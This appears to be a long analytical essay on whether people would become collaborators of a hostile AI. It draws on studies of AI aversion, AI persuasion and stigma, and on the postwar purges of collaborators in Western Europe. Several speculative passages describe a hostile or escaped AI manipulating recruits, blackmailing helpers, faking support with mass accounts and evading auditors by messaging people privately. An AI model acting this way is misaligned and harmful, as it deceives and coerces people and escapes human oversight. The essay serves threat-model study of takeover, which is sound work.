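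The evidence suggests that people become less comfortable with AI as they learn how it works. In 2025, the marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it, because they are more likely to find it magical. Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries with more education and internet use, but such countries differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't show that education makes people warier. Being good with numbers may also have a different effect from knowing about AI. In Logg's weight-guessing experiment, people who were better with numbers relied more on the algorithm's advice.

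If the finding about knowledge holds up, the people most open to being approached by a hostile AI might be those who happily use AI without knowing much about it. Few of them would be the engineers and officials who could help a hostile AI most, but many would own a building or have a bank account.

### What people think of AI and what they do with it

Most Americans in the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, yet OpenAI alone had over a billion weekly users worldwide that month. People evidently keep using technologies despite misgivings about them, as they do with cars and social media.

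In experiments, the gap often runs in the opposite direction. After controlling for other differences between studies, Li and colleagues found that people accepted AI less in their behaviour than in their stated attitudes. Qin and colleagues likewise found that when people preferred AI, the preference was stronger in their attitudes than in their behaviour. Experiments typically make people choose between an AI and an equally available human, but outside the laboratory, people who turn to a chatbot at midnight often have nobody else to ask.

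Heavy use also doesn't mean that people hand over their most important decisions. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's AI, Claude, were about elections or voting, and about one in ten thousand included a request for advice on how to vote.

### Whether distrust protects people from persuasion

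A hostile AI looking for allies would have to persuade people, and AI is now very good at that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about a neutral topic.

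| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted views | Further points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching took about eight hours and included a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

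The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and the accuracy of those claims made little difference. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims.

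The AI also persuaded people to give money. In a separate experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's effect on people's views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants contacted again five to ten months later. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

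These experiments can't show whether distrust of AI protects people, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. They do mention earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is a better test, because participants knew they were using a chatbot. After the first month, the researchers divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The chatbot secretly argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their views.

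| | Eight weeks of secret persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Estimated change in a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Secret persuasion failed partly because the chatbot had few openings for it. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. The arguments also had little effect on people who did see them. Velez and colleagues estimate that these people's views shifted by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings (the top third) saw more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. One possible reason is that the chatbot wrote only a few sentences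 about basic income each time.

Distrust seems to have played a small part. People in the secret group were slightly more likely than others to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it after the study. But they trusted it about as much as the others did and used it about as often during the eight weeks.

The open conversation is stronger evidence that distrust doesn't protect people from persuasion. Participants who had it were far more likely than those who chatted about a neutral subject to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, a difference of 1.55 standard deviations. They also thought it was much more biased, but on average it still changed their minds.

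A specific warning may protect people from AI persuasion better than general suspicion does. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss political questions with an AI that argued against most participants' views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct an AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's views by about half, a difference of roughly two points on a 100-point scale. It did not measurably lower their trust in AI in general.

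Orchinik and Rand also cite earlier experiments in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by talking to it, so distrust may help somewhat. But about half of the AI's effect remained even when people had just read the warning, and a hostile AI would be unlikely to remind them of it.

### A capable AI looking for help

Views on housing policy or basic income are easier to change than a person's willingness to commit a serious crime. Nobody in these experiments risked prison, and the most they could give away was £1. The results are therefore weak evidence of what share of people an AI could turn into collaborators. But they suggest that people who are willing to listen gain little protection from knowing that they are talking to a machine with an agenda.

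AI's influence fades over several months, which would help more against requests that take a long time to carry out than against quick ones. A helper who has to keep a secret server site running for a year might have second thoughts, so the AI would have to keep talking to him. A helper who only has to open a door or copy a file could do it the same afternoon, before the influence faded.

An AI could avoid people's distrust by posing as a human, but someone it had duped might stop helping when he found out. To gain a knowing collaborator, the AI has to reveal what it is at some point, and the remaining dislike of AI would matter then. Whether to help would also be a moral decision, and people accept AI less in moral decisions. However, the moral decisions in the experiments were things like hiring and court judgments, and the extra reluctance was small. Someone asked to help an AI against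 other people might react far more strongly, for reasons that have little to do with algorithms.

An AI that recruited through a popular chatbot would reach people who already trusted it, but its attempts would be visible in the chatbot's messages. Velez and colleagues note that outsiders could detect hidden persuasion by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers. This would work less well if the AI approached only a few carefully chosen users. An AI that had escaped its developers could write to people privately, without auditors seeing the messages, but it would start as a stranger and have to persuade them to reply.

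*In Praise of Computation* reports preliminary findings that people split about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many of them moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, and many others did not. An AI that could hold thousands of conversations at once could tolerate a great many refusals from people who stayed wary, provided that none of them reported it.

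## Whether stigma stops people or only silences them

Someone whom an AI has persuaded to help it may still worry about what other people would think. That worry may stop him from helping, or only make him keep quiet about it. A politician who campaigns for AI legal rights has to risk his reputation, while a man who admires an AI and tells nobody risks very little.

Most of the research is about the stigma of using AI at work, which is milder than being called a traitor.

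### How people judge colleagues who use AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people on whether using AI harms a person's reputation at work. Dolan (2025) describes them in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, easier to replace, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

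They were right to expect this. In another experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other employees. The researchers used 384 versions of the descriptions, and the employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference to this result.

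In the hiring experiment, 801 people first completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people then played hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The researchers told the managers that their pay would depend on their candidate's performance. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while those who used it often were more likely to choose a daily user.

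The participants knew almost nothing else about the people they were judging. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker between colleagues who already know each other.

Some people will even pay to penalise an AI user. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, paid people a bonus of up to £1 for counting emojis in five crowded grids. Some could press a button to see an AI's answer, which was always correct. The researchers then gave each of 491 British participants 40p to keep or spend on destroying the bonuses of people who had counted every grid correctly. Each penny spent destroyed 5p, and the spender gained nothing.

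On average, participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of someone who had no access to the AI, and 36% of the bonus of someone who had used it for all five grids. Half of the participants destroyed 20% or less of the heavy user's bonus, so a minority who destroyed much more raised the average.

This penalty fell on a person rather than a machine, as did the low offers to people represented by AI in the bargaining game. Participants rated heavier users as lazier and less competent, so they seem to have objected to laziness and unearned pay, not disloyalty. That objection would hardly apply to a collaborator who worked hard for the AI.

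Fear of AI may also play a part. *Understanding AI Stigma* (Goh, Yap and Hartanto, 2026) presents a 12-item questionnaire, the AI Stigma scale, developed in five studies with 1,426 people in the United States and Singapore. The items measured a single attitude, and did so in the same way in both countries and for both sexes. People who scored higher tended to be more anxious about AI and about technology in general. This correlation can't show whether anxiety causes any of the stigma, but if it does, an AI attack would probably increase stigma. Researchers could use the scale to check whether stigma rises after an incident such as the breakouts of 2026.

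### Where the penalty disappears

In the last of the experiments by Reif and colleagues, 1,006 people judged how well candidates suited either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty for using AI disappeared for the digital task, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to it than other candidates. Participants who often used AI were also less likely to think AI users were lazy.

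In the emoji experiment too, the more regularly participants used AI themselves, the less they increased someone's punishment for each additional grid that person had used it on. Participants' self-rated knowledge of AI did not predict the same leniency.

The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Scott Claessens, Pierce Veitch and Jim Everett that found a similar difference between tasks. People were criticised much less for using AI to write code or organise a schedule than for using it in social tasks, where others took it as a sign that they cared less.

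The stigma of ordinary use will therefore probably weaken as more people use AI and find tasks that suit it. Young people may not be the first to drop it, however. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, a study of 1,030 people, found that family doctors who advertised their use of AI seemed less warm and less competent than those who said they never used it, especially to younger participants.

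People could stop looking down on AI users and still despise anyone who helped a hostile AI. But when AI use is unremarkable, nobody comments on a collaborator's long conversations with an AI.

### Cutting back and hiding

Whether stigma changes what people do depends partly on whether they can hide their behavior. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, studied a case in which some people couldn't. He hired 450 freelance workers through Upwork to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be offered another session at double the pay, based on an evaluator's feedback. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

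| | AI use private | AI use visible to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed to match the AI | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers followed the AI less when the evaluator could see whether they did, so they made more mistakes. They did this even though Almog had told them that the evaluator would look only for people likely to be accurate in the same task, again with AI's help. Telling them that the evaluator already knew about their good record on Upwork didn't help. They seem to have feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgment.

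The fear was reasonable. Almog later had returning workers rate one another, and tied their pay to the accuracy of the worker he paired them with. They still marked a person down slightly more for following the AI three extra times than for giving one wrong answer.

Stigma did change behaviour, but only modestly. Workers whose AI use was visible to others accepted about a seventh less advice than they would have in private.

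When people can hide their AI use, many do. Almog cites research by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people under-reported their AI use in a university survey, where little was at stake. In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, an earlier presentation of their experiments, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) warned that the penalty for using AI may make employees less willing to disclose that they use it and to share what they have learned about it.

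Hiding AI use also makes honest people harder to believe. In the emoji experiment, people lost 9.7% of their bonus when the software had recorded that they never used the AI, and 11.5% when they only said they hadn't used it. The difference is small, but in a conflict with a hostile AI, anyone who denied helping it could face the same suspicion.

### Moral opposition

A stigma depends on people willing to enforce it, and the people most likely to enforce it are those who think using AI is wrong in itself. Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues studied such people in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*.

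The study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* began by analysing moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. AI attracted about as much of it as vaccines and genetically modified food, two technologies with well-known moral opponents. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

Besides studying headlines, the team surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents said they would still object if AI proved beneficial. Most also thought that the amount of use made no difference and that their objection applied everywhere. Psychologists treat answers like these as signs of a moral conviction rather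 than a practical judgment. People who viewed one use more negatively also tended to view the others more negatively, as if each person had one general feeling about AI.

Fewer than half of people opposed even the least popular use. Michael Inzlicht, who worked on the research, likewise wrote in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's (2026) essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* that people who moralise AI are a minority "despite how loud they are". This is compatible with the polls in which most Americans worry about AI, because a person can fear where the technology is going without thinking it wrong to use a chatbot.

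People give up nothing by telling a pollster that no benefit would change their mind. The team therefore invited earlier participants back, 75 days later in one case and 573 days later in another, for a task in which using AI was to their advantage. A person whose moral opposition had been one standard deviation above average used AI 42% less than the average person. The attitude evidently lasted and led people to forgo a benefit. But such a person still used AI more than half as much as the average participant, so even fairly strong objectors often used it.

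The opponents usually gave practical reasons for their views, but an AI might answer all of these without changing their minds. Opponents would make poor recruits and may be the people most likely to report a collaborator. But most people have no moral objections, and a hostile AI could look for helpers among them.

### The black sheep effect

People tend to judge a member of their own group who breaks its rules more harshly than an outsider who does the same, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. The usual explanation is that a bad member threatens the group's good opinion of itself, and condemning that member helps restore it. If people saw humanity as their group, they might hate a human collaborator more than the AI they served.

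Travaglino, Abrams and colleagues (2014) tested this with disloyalty in *How groups react to disloyalty in the context of intergroup competition*. In the first of three experiments, they put people into minimal groups like Tajfel's and asked them to evaluate loyal members and defectors from both groups. Relative to loyal members, participants marked down defectors from their own group more than defectors from the other group. *The black sheep effect*, a later study of robots as group members, summarises the result by saying that people rated defectors from their own team significantly more negatively than defectors from the rival team.

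That is a lot of resentment over a group that had existed for only a few minutes. Part of it is easy to explain, because in a contest between two teams, someone who leaves the other team may be joining yours.

Harsher ratings also don't always lead to harsher punishment. Rullo, Presaghi and Livi (2015), in *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants*, had 52 students play a competitive game in groups of four, with one player behaving aggressively. Students rated the aggressor more harshly if he belonged to their own group, but they did not retaliate against him more strongly. However, the sample was small, and a bargaining study by Mendoza, Lane and Amodio found that people punished members of their own group more for unfairness. Courts and crowds also punished collaborators after the German occupation of Western Europe.

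Tajfel and Turner claim that disgrace grows with the intensity of a conflict, so people should judge norm violators more harshly under threat. Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter (2026) looked for this effect in two studies, reported in *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19*. People judged those who broke pandemic rules more harshly than those who kept them, but neither a greater threat nor group identity measurably affected the judgment. This is only weak evidence about how people judge traitors, because breaking pandemic rules doesn't mean joining an opposing group.

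### When hidden views come out

Stigma can make a cause look weaker than it is, because some supporters hide their views. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a different view from the one you hold because of what others might think or do. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. People who dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak. If something trivial then makes the opposition look slightly larger, a few more people dare to join it, and their example encourages others, so a government that seemed secure can lose its support.

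Suppose ten people at a company privately think that an AI should govern, and each will say so once enough of the others have. One will speak regardless, two are waiting for two others to speak first, one is waiting for three, one for four, and so on up to nine. Only the first person speaks, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people.

Now suppose that one of those waiting for two others becomes a little bolder and will speak after only one. She becomes the second speaker. Two people have now spoken, so the person still waiting for two becomes the third, and the rest follow in turn until all ten have spoken. Open support has risen from one person to ten without anyone changing their mind about AI, and someone who had counted only open supporters would have had no warning.

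Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people dislike falsifying their preferences and are worse off for it. So they may welcome an excuse to stop. In a takeover attempt, an early success that made the AI look likely to win could give them one. An AI could also run thousands of fake accounts to make its supporters seem numerous.

The same process can work against an AI. Employees of an AI company who privately object to its plans may keep quiet until a few colleagues resign, then leave together. Kuran's theory doesn't predict which hidden views people hold, and the public agreement on human control in November 2026 is poor evidence of them. Most people who openly supported an AI would only talk.

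### Open movements and secret helpers

Stigma is a serious obstacle for a movement that openly takes an AI's side. A party needs candidates who will put their names on a ballot, donors who don't mind publicity and members who will bring their friends. If these people risk losing a job or a marriage, the party will probably stay small. That would deny a hostile AI help such as friendly laws and ministers who would delay a shutdown.

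A man who rents a server site for an AI doesn't need to belong to a political party, and he can condemn AI in public while helping it in secret. The AI can also give him much of what a movement gives its members, including instructions, contact with other helpers if he needs them, and assurance that he is not alone. Stigma would still make his work riskier, because a wife or business partner who discovered it would be more likely to report him. But it would also make him more careful, and once he stopped talking about his views, nobody could argue with him or notice that they were becoming extreme.

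Disapproval could also push a person closer to AI. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that people attach a stigma to colleagues who seem dependent on AI and help them less. Those colleagues then have another reason to ask the AI instead. In *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026) developed a scale of attachment to AI with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. People who were more attached tended to be lonelier and more socially anxious, although attachment was also associated with positive wellbeing. Loneliness may lead people to AI, or AI may take the place of their friends. Either way, someone whose friends have dropped him over his views on AI may be left with only the AI for company, and it probably wouldn't talk him out of those views.

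Stigma would give a hostile AI a means of blackmail. Someone who has done it a small favour, perhaps before he understood what it wanted, has a secret that could ruin him, and the AI can threaten to reveal it unless he does more. The threat is weaker if he expects people to forgive him for confessing early. In the emoji experiment, people who admitted to using the AI for every grid lost 32% of their bonus, while those whom the software had recorded doing so lost 36%. That difference is hardly enough to persuade a frightened person to confess.

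## How Western Europe punished wartime collaborators

The heaviest AI users in the emoji experiment lost about a third of a small bonus. When the German occupation of Western Europe ended in 1944 and 1945, people whose neighbours knew them as collaborators lost their jobs, their civil rights, years of freedom and sometimes their lives. These purges are the closest historical example of what might happen to someone who had helped a hostile AI that then lost.

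### How many people each country punished

The French figures below come mainly from Marc Bergère's *L'épuration en France*, and most of the Belgian ones from Conway's *Justice in Post-War Belgium* (1997). Huyse's *Belgian and Dutch Purges after World War II Compared* (2009) gives the numbers punished and imprisoned in Belgium and the Netherlands. The number of Danish convictions is an official count from Det Statistiske Departement's *Retsopgøret med landssvigerne* (1958), and the number of Danish executions comes from Søndergaard's *I sejrens stund*. The rest are commonly cited totals, of which the other Dutch figures and the numbers of arrests in Norway and Denmark are the roughest.

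| | France | Belgium | Netherlands | Norway | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files opened or cases investigated | 311,263 | 405,067 | about 425,000 | 92,805 | no comparable figure |
| People interned or arrested | 120,000 | up to 40,000 | over 100,000 | about 29,000 | about 40,000 |
| People convicted or otherwise punished by the state | about 98,000 | about 80,000 | about 110,000 | about 46,000 | 13,521 |
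| The same as a share of the population | 0.25% | 1% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Prison sentences | 40,000 | 48,000 | 51,000 | 18,000 | most of the 13,521 |
| Death sentences | 6,763 | 2,940 | about 150 | 30 | 78 |
| Executions after a trial | about 1,500 | 242 | about 40 | 25 | 46 |

The first row is the hardest to compare because Belgian prosecutors opened files on nearly one in twenty inhabitants but took only 57,254 people to court.

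Norway convicted the largest share of its people because its government in exile had made it a crime merely to belong to Nasjonal Samling, the Norwegian fascist party. No other occupied country did this. *Statistikk over landssvik 1940-1945* (Statistisk Sentralbyrå, 1954), the official count, cites an estimate that more than 60,000 people belonged to the party at some point during the occupation. Courts tried both active and passive members, which helps explain why fewer than half of those convicted went to prison.

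Figures for executions differ because people count different groups. Norway executed 25 Norwegians. It also executed 12 Germans for war crimes, which brings the total to 37, but official Norwegian statistics list foreign war criminals separately. Some accounts give 40, which matches neither count and may be rounded.

A French government inquiry in 1948 counted 791 executions, and another in 1952 counted 767, according to the French history website CEHM (2025). Bergère's total is twice as high because he adds 769 people whom military tribunals condemned. He also includes three leading figures of the Vichy regime, the French government that had worked with the Germans.

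The number of death sentences overstates the danger of execution. In France, more than half were passed on absent defendants. *The ultimate punishment* (Luyten, Horvat and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,214 people whom Belgian courts had sentenced to death in person. Most of those sentenced in their absence had presumably fled or gone into hiding.

### Crowds and resistance fighters

The table leaves out killings without trial, which makes France look more lenient than it was. *L'épuration en France* (2022), the notes of a lecture by Bergère, puts these killings at 9,000. Most took place during the fighting that followed the Allied landings, and they were most common where armed resistance bands had operated. A second wave came in the spring of 1945, when prisoners and deportees returned from Germany and people protested that the courts were too slow.

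Other estimates are higher. Chemins de mémoire's *Jean-Marc Berlière*, an interview with a historian of the French police, mentions a 1981 survey that found 8,142 killings in 84 of France's départements. Berlière thinks the true total could be between 12,000 and 14,000. He rejects a figure of 105,000, which came from American war correspondents who had seen some of the violence and assumed the whole country was like that.

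His example of how these killings worked is a dental institute in Paris, where resistance fighters under Communist control ran a prison and a "people's tribunal". They killed between 40 and 46 people, 11 of them women. Some were accused of collaboration. Others were former Communists who had left the party, or private citizens denounced by a neighbour or business rival. On 7 September 1944 the restored legal authorities required the group to hand over its prisoners. The group then continued the killings at night on the banks of the Seine, tying stones to the bodies to sink them.

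People who took revenge on collaborators faced little legal risk. A French amnesty covered any act before 1946 that was intended to help liberate the country, and CEHM reports that many victims' families had failed to get a proper investigation even before it passed. Belgium also gave resistance members an amnesty, and prosecutors in Brussels brought hardly any attacks on suspected collaborators to court.

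Most of the violence was not lethal. Crowds looted houses, beat people and shaved women's heads, often because the women had been friendly with German soldiers. Bergère's lecture puts the number of French women shorn at about 20,000, an estimate based on a few départements. Crowds almost never shaved men's heads. Women also made up about a quarter of the people tried in the French purge, though they were usually about a tenth of criminal defendants.

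Belgian crowds killed far fewer people, probably between 50 and 100. Conway attributes this partly to the speed of the liberation, which left no gap between the Germans leaving and a government returning. But the humiliations were similar. In Antwerp, captors locked suspected women in the lion cages at the zoo. In Leuven, resistance members marched a man through the streets wearing a notice that read "I am a traitor".

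Conway writes that the Belgian crowds mostly wanted to take part in the legal process by catching suspects and handing them over to the authorities. This partly supports believers in species solidarity, who expect ordinary people to turn on traitors without waiting for orders. However, the crowds acted on rumour and often blamed whoever was most exposed. If people hunted for an AI's helpers in the same way, they would catch many innocent people, and a careful helper might join in.

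### How Belgium organised its purge

During the war, the Belgian government in exile had revised the criminal code and assigned the trials of collaborators to military courts, but it had made no plans for holding the suspects. When the Germans left in September 1944, the only legal basis for internment was a decree from 1918.

The Belgian resistance had almost all the weapons, and for the first four weeks after the liberation it made most of the arrests and guarded the prisoners in improvised camps, according to *Internment of suspects of collaboration in Belgium (1944-1946)* (Horvat, Verfaillie and colleagues, 2025). One of these camps was Breendonk, a fort that the SS had recently used as a concentration camp. The police also made hasty arrests after denunciations, and mayors could order internments.

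The state took control in stages. From late September, the Allies supplied the gendarmerie, the national police force, with new weapons. On 28 October the minister of justice took away the mayors' power to intern people and left it mainly to prosecutors. A month later the government disarmed the resistance. It had first offered resistance members priority for jobs as camp guards, so many camps kept the same guards in new uniforms.

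Arbitrary arrests became much less common after that, but the military prosecutors had far more prisoners than they could handle. Committees helped them decide whom to release. Lawyers, mayors, local associations and prominent people also asked for the release of particular prisoners and sometimes succeeded, so how long someone stayed in a camp depended partly on who was willing to speak for them.

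By 1946, 134 chambers of the military courts were hearing cases. A person condemned to death could usually appeal to a higher military court and then to the country's supreme court. After that he could ask for a pardon. The chief military prosecutor gave his advice, the minister of justice decided and the head of state signed. If the pardon was refused, the local military prosecutor had to find a suitable place for the execution and persuade the gendarmerie to supply a firing squad, which it was reluctant to do because it feared the job would discredit it with the public.

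The 242 executions broke with Belgian tradition. The country had carried out only 79 between 1830 and 1940, and since 1863 it had pardoned everyone condemned to death, except during the First World War. Luyten and colleagues found that about nine in ten of the people shot had taken some part in violence. About a quarter had served in units that hunted resistance fighters, Jews, Allied airmen and men avoiding forced labour in Germany. Another 27 had helped to murder 27 civilians around Courcelles, in revenge for the killing of a mayor who supported the Germans.

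Whether a prisoner was pardoned depended almost as much on timing as on the crime. Until the spring of 1946, prosecutors tended to advise against a pardon and ministers usually agreed. From April 1946 to 1952, prosecutors opposed a pardon in 80% of cases, but ministers spared the prisoner in 81%.

Most Belgians had wanted harsher punishment. Censors who opened private letters in April 1945 reported a unanimous desire for it. Such letters may exaggerate, and the censors may have shared the feeling, but the events of the following month support their reports. As survivors came home from the German camps, crowds in many towns attacked collaborators and wrecked their houses. In Ostend they threw a former Gestapo employee into the harbour, where he drowned. The government ordered some of the suspects it had released to be detained again, but it also became more determined to finish the trials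 quickly. The anger that had dominated Belgian politics lasted little more than a year, and by the end of the autumn the censors' reports no longer mentioned the subject.

### Soldiers, informers, officials and businessmen

The official Danish statistics show how much the treatment of collaborators depended on what they had done. These are the men whom the courts convicted of a single type of offence:

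| Offence | Men convicted | Tried by mid-1946 | Never detained before trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| German military service | 6,930 | 72% | 1.5% |
| Police-like service for the Germans | 1,337 | 74% | 0.4% |
| Informing | 306 | 68% | 1% |
| Profiteering | 1,114 | 11% | 33% |

Collaborators who had served as soldiers were simple to prosecute because they had enlisted and worn a uniform, while a case against a builder who had worked for the German army could take years to prepare. Danish law was also more lenient toward most profiteers. Under the treason law of June 1945, the normal minimum sentence was four years, and suspects had to stay in custody at least until the first verdict. The profiteering law passed that August, which covered all but the worst profiteers, set four years as the maximum and did not require detention.

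The delay helped the profiteers, because the courts became milder from 1947. Lyngholm and Lundtofte's *From Revenge to Probation Service* quotes a Danish newspaper's joke that lawyers had managed to make a net that caught the small fish and let the big ones slip through.

Danish courts convicted 644 women, 400 of whom had informed on somebody, but informers were a small group among the convicted men. People hated informers because their victims were often neighbours. Søndergaard lists informers, along with torturers and murderers, among the 46 people Denmark executed.

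Countries differed widely in how they treated officials. France disciplined between 22,000 and 28,000 civil servants, with penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal without a pension. About three-quarters of the prefects, who ran the départements for the central government, received some penalty, and 166 of them lost their careers. According to Bergère's lecture, senior officials were generally more likely to be punished than junior ones.

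Both this and the complaint that the powerful escaped can be true, because people could be dismissed without going to prison. *The People's Anger*, in the London Review of Books, describes how senior Vichy figures realised earlier than their subordinates that the Allies would win, and fled abroad. A French court condemned one of them, René Bonnefoy, to death in his absence in 1946. He came out of hiding in 1955 and went unpunished.

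Belgium largely spared its senior civil servants, who had run the country under German supervision and whom the new government needed to keep running it. Very few major industrialists were held to account either. They argued that keeping their factories open had saved their workers from unemployment and the country from starvation, and some lobbied the prime minister, Achille Van Acker, to end the investigations. In May 1945 his government issued a decree that narrowed the definition of economic collaboration and stated that inquiries must not hold up the recovery of industry and farming.

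Norway tried to distinguish willing traders from reluctant ones. Its wartime decree treated business with the Germans as improper if, for example, the trader had approached them himself or had tried to expand the work without being forced to. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on what someone intended several years earlier. Norwegian courts also ordered party members to pay about 290 million kroner in compensation.

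France mainly sought money from collaborators. Committees on illicit profits summoned 123,000 people and businesses, and Bergère considers this the most effective part of the economic purge. The committees recovered small debts more successfully than large ones. According to the notes of Bergère's lecture, the state had collected about 30 billion francs in 1948 out of the 130 billion it should have received, but the final total is unknown.

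Many of an AI's most useful helpers would resemble the wartime profiteers. People who rented out warehouses or sold servers would have signed ordinary contracts, and they could say they hadn't known who the customer was or had been too afraid to refuse. They would have no uniform or party card to identify them as collaborators. If they also owned something the country needed for its recovery, the government would have an incentive to accept their excuses.

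### How quickly governments relented

The most common French penalty was "national degradation", which courts imposed on about 95,000 people. It took away civic rights, such as the right to vote, but did not require imprisonment. Most of those who did go to prison were released early. France held more than 40,000 people for collaboration at the start of 1945, 20,000 in 1947 and fewer than 1,000 in 1954. Amnesty laws cleared many of the rest, and the general amnesty of 1953 allowed Vichy officials to return from abroad.

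The other countries also released many collaborators early. A 1948 Norwegian law allowed people sentenced to between six months and eight years to be released after serving half their sentence, and by October 1951 the government had pardoned 2,315 people. Belgium never declared an amnesty, but it released many prisoners in the early 1950s. Denmark halved its minimum sentence in 1946 and introduced parole for collaborators, only 26% of whom served their full term. According to Slægtshistorisk Forening for Storkøbenhavn's *Retsopgøret* (2023), 60 were still in prison in 1954, when 50,000 people signed a protest against early pardons. The last three left prison in 1960.

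This did not mean that governments had forgiven anyone. In September 1945, four months after Denmark's liberation, the resistance leader and government minister Mogens Fog warned that the country would harm itself if it created a "criminal pariah caste" that opposed democracy for life. The head of the private organisations that looked after released prisoners warned against casting 10,000 people out of society, and feared that ordinary employers would not dare to hire them. Van Acker, who had promised to strike quickly and hard, said in December 1945 that nobody rebuilds on hatred. By the late 1940s, governments also faced a new enemy in the Cold War.

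Their practical worry would also apply after a failed AI takeover. The country would need engineers and administrators, and some of the people who knew most about AI might be among the collaborators. A large group with no future in human society would also be easy for the next hostile AI to recruit.

In Denmark, leniency helped serious offenders most. Lyngholm and Lundtofte studied the records of about 100 convicted collaborators. Minor offenders, such as young men who had volunteered for the German army, faced trial first and left prison in 1946 and 1947, when people were still angry. Only about a third of them settled smoothly into steady work. Former members of the Hipo, an auxiliary police force that had terrorised other Danes for the Germans, came out several years later, when the economy had improved and the public had lost interest. Of the 67 Hipo members in the sample, 50 seemed to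 have good prospects by the end of their probation.

Disgrace often outlasted the sentence. A 21-year-old whom the study calls Erik took six months to find a job in his home town after serving time for fighting with the Germans. He lost it after eight days because his colleagues told the boss to choose between him and them. A former informer was working in a Copenhagen shop about ten years later when someone anonymously told her employer about her past. People seem to have judged these offenders especially harshly, as the black sheep effect predicts for disloyal members of a group. Many convicts coped by moving away, and some changed their surnames. Coping this way would be harder now that anyone can search for a name.

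### Why the trials could happen

All these punishments depended on Germany losing the war. Most of the governments that set up the courts had been in exile during the occupation and returned only after the Germans retreated or surrendered. Denmark formed its new government in Copenhagen in May 1945, when the German forces there surrendered. In Belgium, Allied support and weapons helped the government take charge of the purge. Berlière says that in the parts of France that Allied and French armies had not liberated, the new officials often could not control local revenge.

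If Germany had won, the Norwegians and Belgians who helped the Germans would have kept their posts and faced no prosecution for the same acts, and members of the resistance would have been put on trial instead.

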